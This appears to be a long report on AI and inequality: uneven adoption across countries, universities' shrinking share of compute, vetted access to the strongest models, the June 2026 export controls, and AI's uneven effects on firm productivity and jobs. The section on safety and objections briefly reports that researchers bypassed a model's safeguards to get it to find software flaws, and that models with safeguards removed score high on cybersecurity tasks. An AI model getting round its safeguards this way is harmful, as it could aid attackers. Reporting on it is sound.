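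Differences in jobs are likely to last longer. Claude is most useful for office work and programming, and rich countries have more workers in those jobs. Appel and colleagues list this among the likely causes, along with regulation, trust in AI and awareness of the product. However, in Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular users, those in high-income countries estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than users elsewhere did, by about 10 percentage points. The survey covered only people who already use Claude, so it doesn't measure how much AI could do for a farmer or street vendor who doesn't.

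Some countries have little or no Claude use because Anthropic doesn't offer it there. Appel and colleagues put them in a separate category on their map, "Claude not available". A score near zero would reflect Anthropic's decision about where to operate, and people in those countries may still use other AI products heavily. Governments also limit access to particular models.

### What earlier technologies suggest

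In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread between countries over the past two centuries. They distinguished how long a technology took to reach a country from how intensively the country used it in the long run. The delay between rich and poor countries shrank over time, but the gap in intensity widened. Comin and Mestieri concluded that late arrival accounted for much of the divergence in incomes in the 19th century, while differences in intensity of use accounted for the divergence in the 20th.

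Poorer countries used to adopt new technologies late, but with more recent technologies their logistic curves have had lower ceilings. AI would fit this later pattern if it reached almost every country quickly but poorer countries did much less with it. This quick spread has largely happened. Misra and colleagues found that use rose sharply after major product launches, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's in early 2025.

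The evidence on intensity is thin, and Microsoft's estimates don't measure it. Anthropic's index reflects intensity, but mixes it with the number of users and Claude's popularity. The tasks people use Claude for give some indication. In August 2025, coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, and in November the share of coursework was highest in the poorest countries. This looks like use by programmers and students that has not yet spread to ordinary offices and shops. Anthropic interprets it as an early stage of adoption that richer countries have already passed through, but a country where adoption will level off at a low level would look the same at this stage.

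If people get better at using AI with practice, adopting it late could itself reduce how much a country benefits. In the February 2026 data, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, even when the tasks, models and countries were the same. Practice may explain less than the full 4 points, because early users may have been more skilled to begin with and those who got poor results may have stopped using it.

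The cost of using AI heavily may be a larger obstacle. As work moves from chatbots to agents, AI is becoming more like cars and electricity, which were cheap to use a little but expensive to use a lot. Providers charge much the same dollar price everywhere for the tokens agents use. A company whose engineers earn $10,000 a year has less reason to spend thousands of dollars per engineer on agents than one whose engineers earn $200,000, even if the agents save both companies the same number of hours.

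## Universities, computing power and access to the strongest models

Building an advanced AI model, or studying one closely, takes far more computing power (compute) than using it. A university's students may therefore use a chatbot every day even though none of its researchers could train one like it.

Researchers measure the ability to build and study AI only indirectly, usually through counts of who produces notable models, records of who owns the largest computers, the hardware reported in research papers, and surveys of what researchers can use.

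### Who builds models and who owns the computers

In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models and academia produced none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). These figures use a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many users. The list probably favors firms somewhat, because few university projects have a mass audience.

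Companies also account for a growing share of the computing power in large AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine when it started operating. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have a long history in supercomputing, had very little. Users may be elsewhere, though, since cloud companies rent out time on many of the machines.

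The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and end in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is still broadly representative. But the missing machines probably belong mostly to companies, which have more reason than universities not to disclose them. Google, for example, publishes little about how it deploys its own chips. In the extreme case that the data include every public machine but only 15 percent of all capacity, the public share of the total would be about 3 percent instead of 20.

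The computing power of the leading company-owned computers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, company computers that started level with public ones would be about eight times as powerful after six years. Few public budgets could match that growth. Colossus, the leading computer in March 2025, belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. It contained 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

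### What university researchers can use

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed found that large firms and elite universities had increased their presence at leading conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, while that of lower-ranked universities had shrunk. They attributed this to a "compute divide". Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) added that academics without compute can't scrutinize the strongest systems. According to Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a group without industrial-scale compute can study small models and applications but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best model.

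A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, which Allen and Taufer cite, found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget to rent more from cloud companies.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading conferences on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest reported set-up by the peak speed of each GPU. The median result rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 median equals four A100s, the most common GPU in the later papers, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion.

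The table compares these medians with the leading AI supercomputers. The 2019 leader, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 chips, each with a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second.

| Trillion operations per second | 2019–2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputer | 3.5 million (2019) | 200 million | over 50-fold |
| Median paper's largest set-up | 91 (2020) | 1,248 | 14-fold |
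| Ratio | 38,000 | 160,000 | 4-fold |

The ratio's growth is more informative than its size, because a supercomputer serves many projects and a paper reports only one. Hardware in the median paper improved about 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.6-fold for individual chips in leading supercomputers. University researchers seem to have gained mainly from better chips, while companies also bought many more of them.

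Unlike the late starters in hybrid corn, universities were early and then fell behind as the cost of taking part rose. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some of the ideas behind large language models came from academic laboratories. The compute used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, growing roughly fivefold a year. A laboratory that always owned four of the newest GPUs would fall behind this growth by a factor of about three every year.

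### Does more computing power make papers more influential?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the papers that used the most hardware were also the most influential, as measured by citations and awards. They used a language model to extract the GPU details from each paper, after checking it against 400 papers they had labeled by hand. The citation comparison covers only papers from 2020 to 2023, so that each had time to be cited.

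GPU capability was far more concentrated than citations or awards. In each of those years, the top fifth of papers by GPU capability had 84 to 90 percent of all reported capability but only 27 to 32 percent of citations and 20 to 33 percent of awards. Among well-equipped papers, 14.5 percent were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent of other papers.

Among papers on the same topic from the same year, tenfold more hardware was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher. Adding hardware to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citations it explained by only 0.42 percentage points. The association was smaller and statistically uncertain under a different method of adjusting citations for field. The number of GPUs predicted citations and awards more consistently than how new they were, so a few dozen older chips may be more useful to a laboratory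 than a handful of the latest.

The hardware measure is rough because it records peak speed, not hours of use. A paper whose experiments used four GPUs for a year scores the same as one whose experiments used them for a day. Such noise usually makes a link look weaker than it is. Only 38.5 percent of the papers reported both the model and the number of their GPUs, but whether they did so was only weakly related to the type of institution.

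Two other limits matter more for the compute divide. Every paper in the sample got into a leading conference, so the data leave out projects that never started because the team had no GPUs. Comparing papers within topics also hides the effect of compute on the choice of topic. Papers on agents, code models and language modeling reported much more hardware than papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. If a researcher with four GPUs studies syntax because four are too few to study agents, the study compares her only with other syntax researchers.

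The result is therefore good news for academics who want to publish influential work on modest equipment. It doesn't address Besiroglu and colleagues' concern about whether outsiders can examine the strongest systems at all. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. In that study, Hao and coauthors did find that GPU resources were associated with both publication and citations.

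### Richer and poorer universities

Spending on computing research also varies among universities. Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities in the top research tier, R1. In fiscal 2024, the median university spent $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal program to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states. These are totals for each university, so part of the difference may reflect university size.

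The gap between departments seems to be widening because research spending is rising fastest at the top. In a survey of 57 American computing departments that grant doctorates, median research spending rose by about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Over the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. In fiscal 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of this research, kept its total funding steady but made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent.

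Allen and Taufer suspect a cycle in which departments with money can pay for proposal staff, equipment and time away from teaching, which help them win more money. They present this as a hypothesis for the field to test, and research spending is only a rough guide to compute. Some funding programs may speed up the cycle. For example, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, which favors existing teams. If Allen and Taufer are right, poorer universities will be more limited in the AI research they can do.

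The outlook is more hopeful for research that only uses AI as a tool. Chesterman and Loy note that free or cheap tools now help with coding, statistics and experimental design, which could give poorly funded laboratories abilities that only elite ones used to have. They add that unreliable internet access and weaker performance in languages other than English limit the benefit.

### Models that need permission

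Some models are unavailable even to people who can pay. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that the company offers only to organizations it has vetted. Security teams apply through one program and life scientists through another. At $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, a project with 10 million tokens of input and 2 million of output would cost $160, so vetting is a bigger barrier than cost for a small team.

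Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, so most scientists lose little by using Fable. The safeguards mainly hinder researchers whose legitimate work resembles a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon.

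By default, Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This could deter hospitals, which must protect patient records. Anthropic plans a version of the monitoring that leaves data in the customer's own storage. Until that version is available, it exempts only some customers in the cybersecurity program.

Companies also have models that no outsider can use. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project, about 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check. Mathematicians at any university can therefore verify much of the work, but they can't give the model their own problems.

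Anthropic has since widened the gap between the models it can build and the models it sells. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism of the company from the AI safety community. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which slows its own researchers as well as its customers.

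### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its best models, on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. The restriction lasted two and a half weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

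British and American users alike lost both models, because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available, so a British company that had been using Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned worldwide on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). For access to Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lists vetting as a condition but not nationality.

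Mythos 5 returned to American organizations first. The government approved its return to a set of them on June 26, and on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing the rest of its domestic and international partners. In June, the trade site SecurityWeek listed the British telecoms company BT among the partners. If Anthropic's July 1 update covered all partners, BT waited about five days longer than the first American ones.

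Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, called the implications severe, because British companies that build on American models would be a step behind if such orders became frequent. The June episode is weak evidence of a lasting disadvantage, since it was short and affected Americans equally. But it affected Americans only because the company could not verify nationality. Otherwise, the company would have cut off only foreigners, and the order would have created a real gap between countries.

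### The safety case and the objections

The safety case for restricting access rests mainly on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time, and than all but the most skilled human experts. This skill helps both defenders and attackers, so giving defenders the model first gives them time to fix the flaws it finds. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argues more broadly that advanced models should have to pass tests and audits, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that governments should block or reverse the release of those that fail.

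Restricting a model achieves less if other models can do the same things. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back, and the test covered only one narrow technique. Still, newer scores suggest that an advantage in this area fades quickly. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Restriction seems to provide months of protection, which may still be enough time to repair important software.

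Safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic expected the safeguards on Fable 5 to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The filter that Anthropic added to get the export controls lifted flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. A student learning to debug software would notice this more than a large bank with approved access to Mythos.

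Providers also decide who gets access to their strongest models. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a firm's terms and technical choices set conditions that affected people can't easily negotiate. He argues that the risk is greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, its provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can review them. Project Glasswing, the program that gave outsiders their first access to Mythos models, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Starting with firms whose software millions of people use makes sense for security, but it also gave AI-rich organizations a head start.

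Governments can also be opaque. The June order came without an explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks that ended it as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is not a published standard. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

The objection about scrutiny seems the strongest. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should instead judge the quality of research and act as a counterweight to private interests. That role needs less compute than training a model, but it needs access to more than the filtered models that customers see. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants a law to require them.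 This would let outsiders check a company's claims without giving the public dangerous abilities, but it would not help the many academics who are not chosen.

### Open-weight models and public computers

Anyone with enough hardware can run, alter and examine an open-weight model without permission, because its maker publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. An order like the one in June could not switch off a copy that a British university had already downloaded. Publishing the weights also means that nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and that users can remove its safeguards.

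Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That is a good estimate of how far behind the frontier researchers who rely on open weights have to work. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, this delays researchers' access to stronger models more than it permanently limits what they can use.

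Hardware still limits what universities can do with open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 320 gigabytes in total, so the typical academic in the 2024 survey couldn't load the model, let alone retrain it. A model with 100 billion parameters would fit easily. Published weights also don't usually come with the training data, and a researcher who wants to know how a training choice changes a model's behavior has to train several models and compare them.

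Public computing programs can fill part of this gap. ACCESS, an NSF program, allocates time on shared research computers. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review, and it has served more than 2,000 institutions. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Both programs have reached all 50 states.

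Richer institutions still use most of the computing time. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities made up about 71 percent of users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the time, according to Allen and Taufer. Part of this reflects where researchers work. These figures also predate the NAIRR pilot, so they can't show whether the newer program spreads access more widely.

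The programs are small next to company spending. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run NAIRR, one two-hundredth of the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the award pays for operations, not a rival machine. Public compute on this scale won't let universities build frontier models, but it could let many more of them run large open-weight models and train small ones. That is enough for much of the testing that Marciniak and Besiroglu worry about losing.

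It is not yet clear how many poorer universities will benefit. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and the new center is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will operate. A researcher with a heavy teaching load and no technical staff may need help with applications and software as much as she needs GPUs.

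## Effects on productivity and competition between firms

Firms that use AI tend to be more productive than firms that don't, but many of them were already more productive before they adopted it. Whether AI widens their lead matters to the firms behind them. A firm that adopts late can still catch up if it stays in business, but staying in business is harder if competitors have taken its customers in the meantime.

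### Separating AI's effect from a head start

The average gap between adopters and non-adopters has two parts:

Observed gap = (adopters with AI − the same adopters without AI) + (adopters without AI − non-adopters)

The productivity gap between firms that use AI and firms that don't has two parts: the effect of AI, and the difference that would have existed without it, which economists call selection. Suppose adopters sell $116,000 per worker and non-adopters $100,000. If the adopters would have sold $112,000 without AI, selection accounts for $12,000 of the $16,000 gap and AI for $4,000. Researchers can't observe the $112,000, so they have to estimate it from other firms.

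Reverse causation is a related problem. A firm that has a good year has more money to spend on AI, so success can lead to adoption. Using data on 21,559 American firms, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that the firms investing most in AI increased their workforce by roughly 10 percent after adopting it, while light users saw no significant change. AI may have helped the heavy users grow, but a startup that has just raised money also hires people and buys AI tokens.

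Comparing each firm with its own past controls for its lasting advantages, but not for events that coincide with adoption. The most reliable solution is to assign AI to firms at random. Otherwise, researchers need a cause of adoption unrelated to the firm's own prospects, data showing that adopters and non-adopters were on similar paths beforehand, and enough later data to get past the initial productivity dip of the J-curve.

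Even a study that assigns AI to firms by lottery can overstate what the economy gains from it if the firms compete with each other. Suppose AI helps a shop take $5,000 of sales from a rival across the street that didn't get it. The gap between their sales grows by $10,000, but their combined sales don't change. The study can still correctly show which firms are gaining on their rivals.

### What executives report

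*Firm Data on AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 about how AI had affected their firms. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not changed employment. The paper calculates an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent over the three years, counting each effect below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and each larger one as 7.5 percent.

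The same executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, from 0.9 percent in Germany and Australia to 2.3 percent in the United States. Sixty percent expected no effect. The 12 percent who expected a gain of more than 5 percent, counted at 7.5 percent each, contribute 0.12 × 7.5 = 0.9 points, or most of the average. If their firms gained 20 percent instead, the average would be about 2.9 percent.

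These executives have been good at predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead, but no one has yet been able to check their three-year forecasts about AI. In Britain, larger and higher-paying firms expected bigger gains, so the productivity gap between firms will widen if those forecasts are right.

Executives may also perceive larger gains from AI than are reflected in their revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, who on average estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. Their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and employment implied a gain of only about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4 percent elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects quality improvements and sales that haven't come in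 yet, though the executives could also be too optimistic.

The gains were most closely linked to investing in AI to develop new products or reach customers, rather than just to cut costs. Some of those gains may have been sales taken from competitors.

McKinsey found a similar gap between individual and company gains. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed to their organization's operating profit. The 37 percent figure was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of AI-using organizations that were scaling AI up had risen from 38 to 44 percent. About 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

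In the Census Bureau's data, Bonney and colleagues found that firms performed better commercially when they used AI in more business functions, for more tasks and with more investment in their operations. The link held in regressions that controlled for other measured firm traits. But a successful firm has more functions in which to try AI and more money to spend on it, so we can't tell from the regressions whether AI use improved performance or better performance led to more AI use.

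The regressions also linked wider use of AI across business functions, and more operational investment, to reductions in employment. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for these two factors. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Firms that build AI into how they operate seem to be changing more than firms whose employees only use it to write and search.

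### Comparing similar firms

The most ambitious attempt to correct for adopters' head start is *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. It uses an annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States from 2019 to 2024, linked to the firms' accounts. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business.

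AI adopters in the EU had about 16 percent higher sales per employee than non-adopters of similar age and size in the same country, sector and year. The gap fell to 2.8 percent after also accounting for investment, profitability, debt and total assets, so most of it reflected advantages adopters already had.

To deal with any remaining bias, they replaced each European firm's own adoption with that of similar American firms. For each European firm, they found the five American firms in the same sector and size class that were closest in four traits: investment per employee, whether they had issued bonds or shares, whether they had introduced new products or processes, and whether they formally monitored their performance. If at least three of the five used AI, the European firm counted as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. A European firm's good year or ambitious boss can't affect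 whether American firms use AI, so neither should distort the result.

This method gave a productivity gain of 4.1 percent. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 percent. The table shows the results by size, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Employees | Estimated effect on sales per employee | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
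| 5–9 | −5.9% | −19% to +7% |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | −13% to +5% |
| 50–249 | +4.0% | −1% to +9% |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | +3% to +13% |

Only the largest firms show a clear gain. The ranges for the size groups are probably somewhat wider than reported, because the economists used a less cautious method of calculating standard errors for them than for the main result. The effect of AI was also larger in firms that invested more in complements, by 5.9 points for each extra percentage point of total assets spent on training and by 2.4 points for each extra percentage point spent on software and data.

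Two European firms in the same country, sector, year and size class get different American matches only because they differ in the four traits. Firms that innovate and monitor their performance are probably more productive with or without AI, and the controls include neither trait. The 4 percent estimate may therefore still include some of this advantage.

A 4 percent productivity gain among firms that use AI is hard to reconcile with executives' reports. If the 69 percent of firms that use AI had each gained that much, the average gain across all firms would be about 2.8 percent, nearly ten times the 0.29 percent that executives reported. Some executives may overlook gradual gains, and many of the 69 percent may hardly use AI.

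*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026), a study of listed companies, found no such gain for large firms. It used a language model to find companies that said in their quarterly investor calls that they were using or investing in AI, and counted a company as an adopter after two such quarters in a row. Adopters had been larger than other companies before they adopted, so the study paired 1,296 of them with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, margins and recent growth.

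Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of matched firms. Afterward it grew 1.6 points faster, though this was only marginally significant. Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as a J-curve starting to turn upward. However, the earliest adopters appear only in the first period and the latest only in the second, so part of the change may come from comparing different sets of companies.

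Over the whole period, the effect on revenue per employee was not significant for small, mid-sized or large companies, and the estimate for the largest was slightly negative. Companies may also talk about AI to investors without using it, or announce AI projects during a wider restructuring.

American banks are an extreme case of selection. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports that banks that adopted generative AI were more productive than others, but that adoption itself reduced their annual return on assets by 0.46 percentage points. The estimate comes from comparing adopters with a weighted mix of other banks. Banks typically earn about 1 percent a year on their assets, so the reduction would equal nearly half of an ordinary bank's profit. That seems too large an effect for a new technology, and something else may have hurt the adopting banks at the same time. The direction of the effect,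 at least, fits the early dip of the J-curve.

Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) plotted the productivity of AI adopters and non-adopters and found almost identical distributions. They argue that adopters would be pulling ahead if AI were already delivering meaningful gains. But productivity varies so much between firms that a modest gain would be hard to see. In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, a firm at the 90th percentile had about 13 times the sales per employee of one at the 10th, so a 4 percent gain would barely move the distribution.

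### Trials that assigned AI at random

Randomized trials have found large gains on particular tasks. Rice and Guerrini list several, including a 15 percent improvement in customer support and 26 percent more completed coding tasks. A firm gains less if the task is a small part of its work or if something else, such as a shortage of customers, limits its sales.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments with millions of users and products at a large online retailer. The effect of generative AI on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on how much the AI added to what the retailer was already doing in each application. The four applications that raised sales were together worth about $5 per consumer a year. The experiments do not show whether a small shop using the same tools would gain as much,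 or whether some of the added sales came from other retailers.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya. They randomly assigned each entrepreneur either a standard business guide or a WhatsApp adviser powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to act as a Kenyan business mentor.

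On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But according to the published version of the study, businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser than similar businesses without it, while those that had been doing well may have done more than 15 percent better. If a strong business started with twice the revenue of a weak one, changes of that size would leave it with about 2.6 times as much.

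The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference to judgment. An AI adviser can suggest ten reasonable ideas, but the owner has to know which of them suits the business. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 was, but better advice may not solve this problem, since differences in advice did not explain why some businesses did better than others. The difference between the groups was the study's main finding, but the results for each group are less certain than the overall result because they are based on fewer businesses.

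Knowing where to use AI also seems to matter. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports on a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received technical training and credits to use leading AI models (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

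The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They demanded 39.5 percent less outside investment, and their demand for labor was unchanged. The program lasted ten weeks, and startups often begin with little or no revenue (one went from nothing to $40,000), so the results don't imply that an established company would double its sales.

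Because both groups had the same AI, the trial measures the value of the examples, not of the AI itself. This is encouraging for lagging firms, since case studies are easy to share and a firm that lacks ideas can copy them. However, the examples helped the top startups most, with the largest gains in revenue and investment at the 90th percentile and above.

### Concentration or competition

*AI and the Economy* (2026), a literature review, describes AI as able to both lower barriers to entry and strengthen dominant firms.

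The argument that AI could increase market concentration starts from "superstar" firms, which use technology to serve huge markets with relatively few workers. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* cites research by Autor and coauthors (2020) showing that American industries in which sales became more concentrated also had the fastest productivity growth and the highest markups over cost. AI could strengthen this tendency if heavy users collect data that improve their systems, and better systems bring them more customers and more data, which firms that adopt later would lack.

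The opposing argument is that AI can help small firms compete because it is unusually cheap and general. A small firm can rent much the same model as a large one and use it for legal drafts, marketing and programming when it can't afford to hire specialists. Data can also help small firms, because many firms can use the same data at once. A newcomer that subscribes to a general model benefits from training on far more text than any single company owns. Large firms would keep an advantage mainly where their own private data matter.

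| | If advantages compound | If cheap tools help small firms compete |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gains | Largest at big firms | At least as large at small firms |
| New firms | Fewer, because entrants lack data and scale | More, because starting up costs less |
| AI specialists | Gather at leading firms | Matter less to most firms |
| New kinds of AI | Large firms extend their lead | Small firms soon follow |
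| Market shares | More concentrated | Less concentrated |

The European productivity results favor the first column, but those for listed companies don't. The European gain for large firms is also small compared with the productivity differences that already existed between firms. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* cites a finding that, within narrow American manufacturing industries, producers at the 90th percentile of productivity get 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as those at the 10th. A 7.9 percent gain at the top and none at the bottom would raise that ratio to about 2.07.

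A productivity gain from AI matters more for competition if it repeats. A one-off gain of 8 percent gives a firm an 8 percent lead until competitors catch up, but an extra 2 percent of growth every year gives it a 22 percent lead after ten years. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated a one-off difference in the level of productivity, so their result doesn't show that advantages compound. Chatterji and colleagues suggest only that the spread of AI may widen differences between firms at first.

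New firms provide the best evidence for the second column. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas within cities before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas it classed as high in AI gained about five more new firms per quarter than they otherwise would have. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while the number of large new firms fell. The paper suggests that founders are using AI instead of hiring managers, which fits the lower demand for capital in the startup trial. But many of the new firms may not survive, and tiny firms may take few sales from large ones.

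*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the leading firms are attracting a rising share of the AI specialists who change employers. This trend matters most for companies that build their own AI. A bakery that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need such a specialist, but a mid-sized manufacturer that wants AI agents connected to its machines might.

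AI agents are also spreading faster among large organizations. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents whose organizations were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 percent among smaller ones. If the smaller organizations were merely late, their share should have risen too. However, one year may be too short to tell, and many of the organizations below $1 billion are large by ordinary standards.

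Cheap coding agents could also weaken some large firms. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. Software companies whose advantage came from spreading the cost of writing code over many customers now have to compete with software those customers build.

None of these firm studies measures market shares, which would be the most direct test of AI's effect on competition. The usual index of concentration squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results, so four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score depends heavily on how the market is defined. According to *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026), American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990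 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. A chain that opens a store in every town can have both effects, because it gains national share while giving each town one more shop.

A rising concentration index doesn't prove that competition has weakened, because an efficient firm that wins customers with lower prices raises it too. Concentration was rising in most American sectors decades before ChatGPT, so to show that AI has weakened competition, researchers would have to find that concentration rose faster in the industries that use the most AI, and that prices or profit margins there rose as well.

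## Effects on jobs, pay and skills

AI can reduce inequality among workers in the same job while increasing it across the workforce as a whole. Suppose two firms each employ a novice who resolves 20 customer calls a day and an expert who resolves 30. One firm buys an AI assistant that helps the novice far more than the expert.

| Calls resolved per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, firm with AI | 20 | 27 |
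| Expert, firm with AI | 30 | 31 |
| Novice, firm without AI | 20 | 20 |
| Expert, firm without AI | 30 | 30 |
| Expert ÷ novice, firm with AI | 1.50 | 1.15 |
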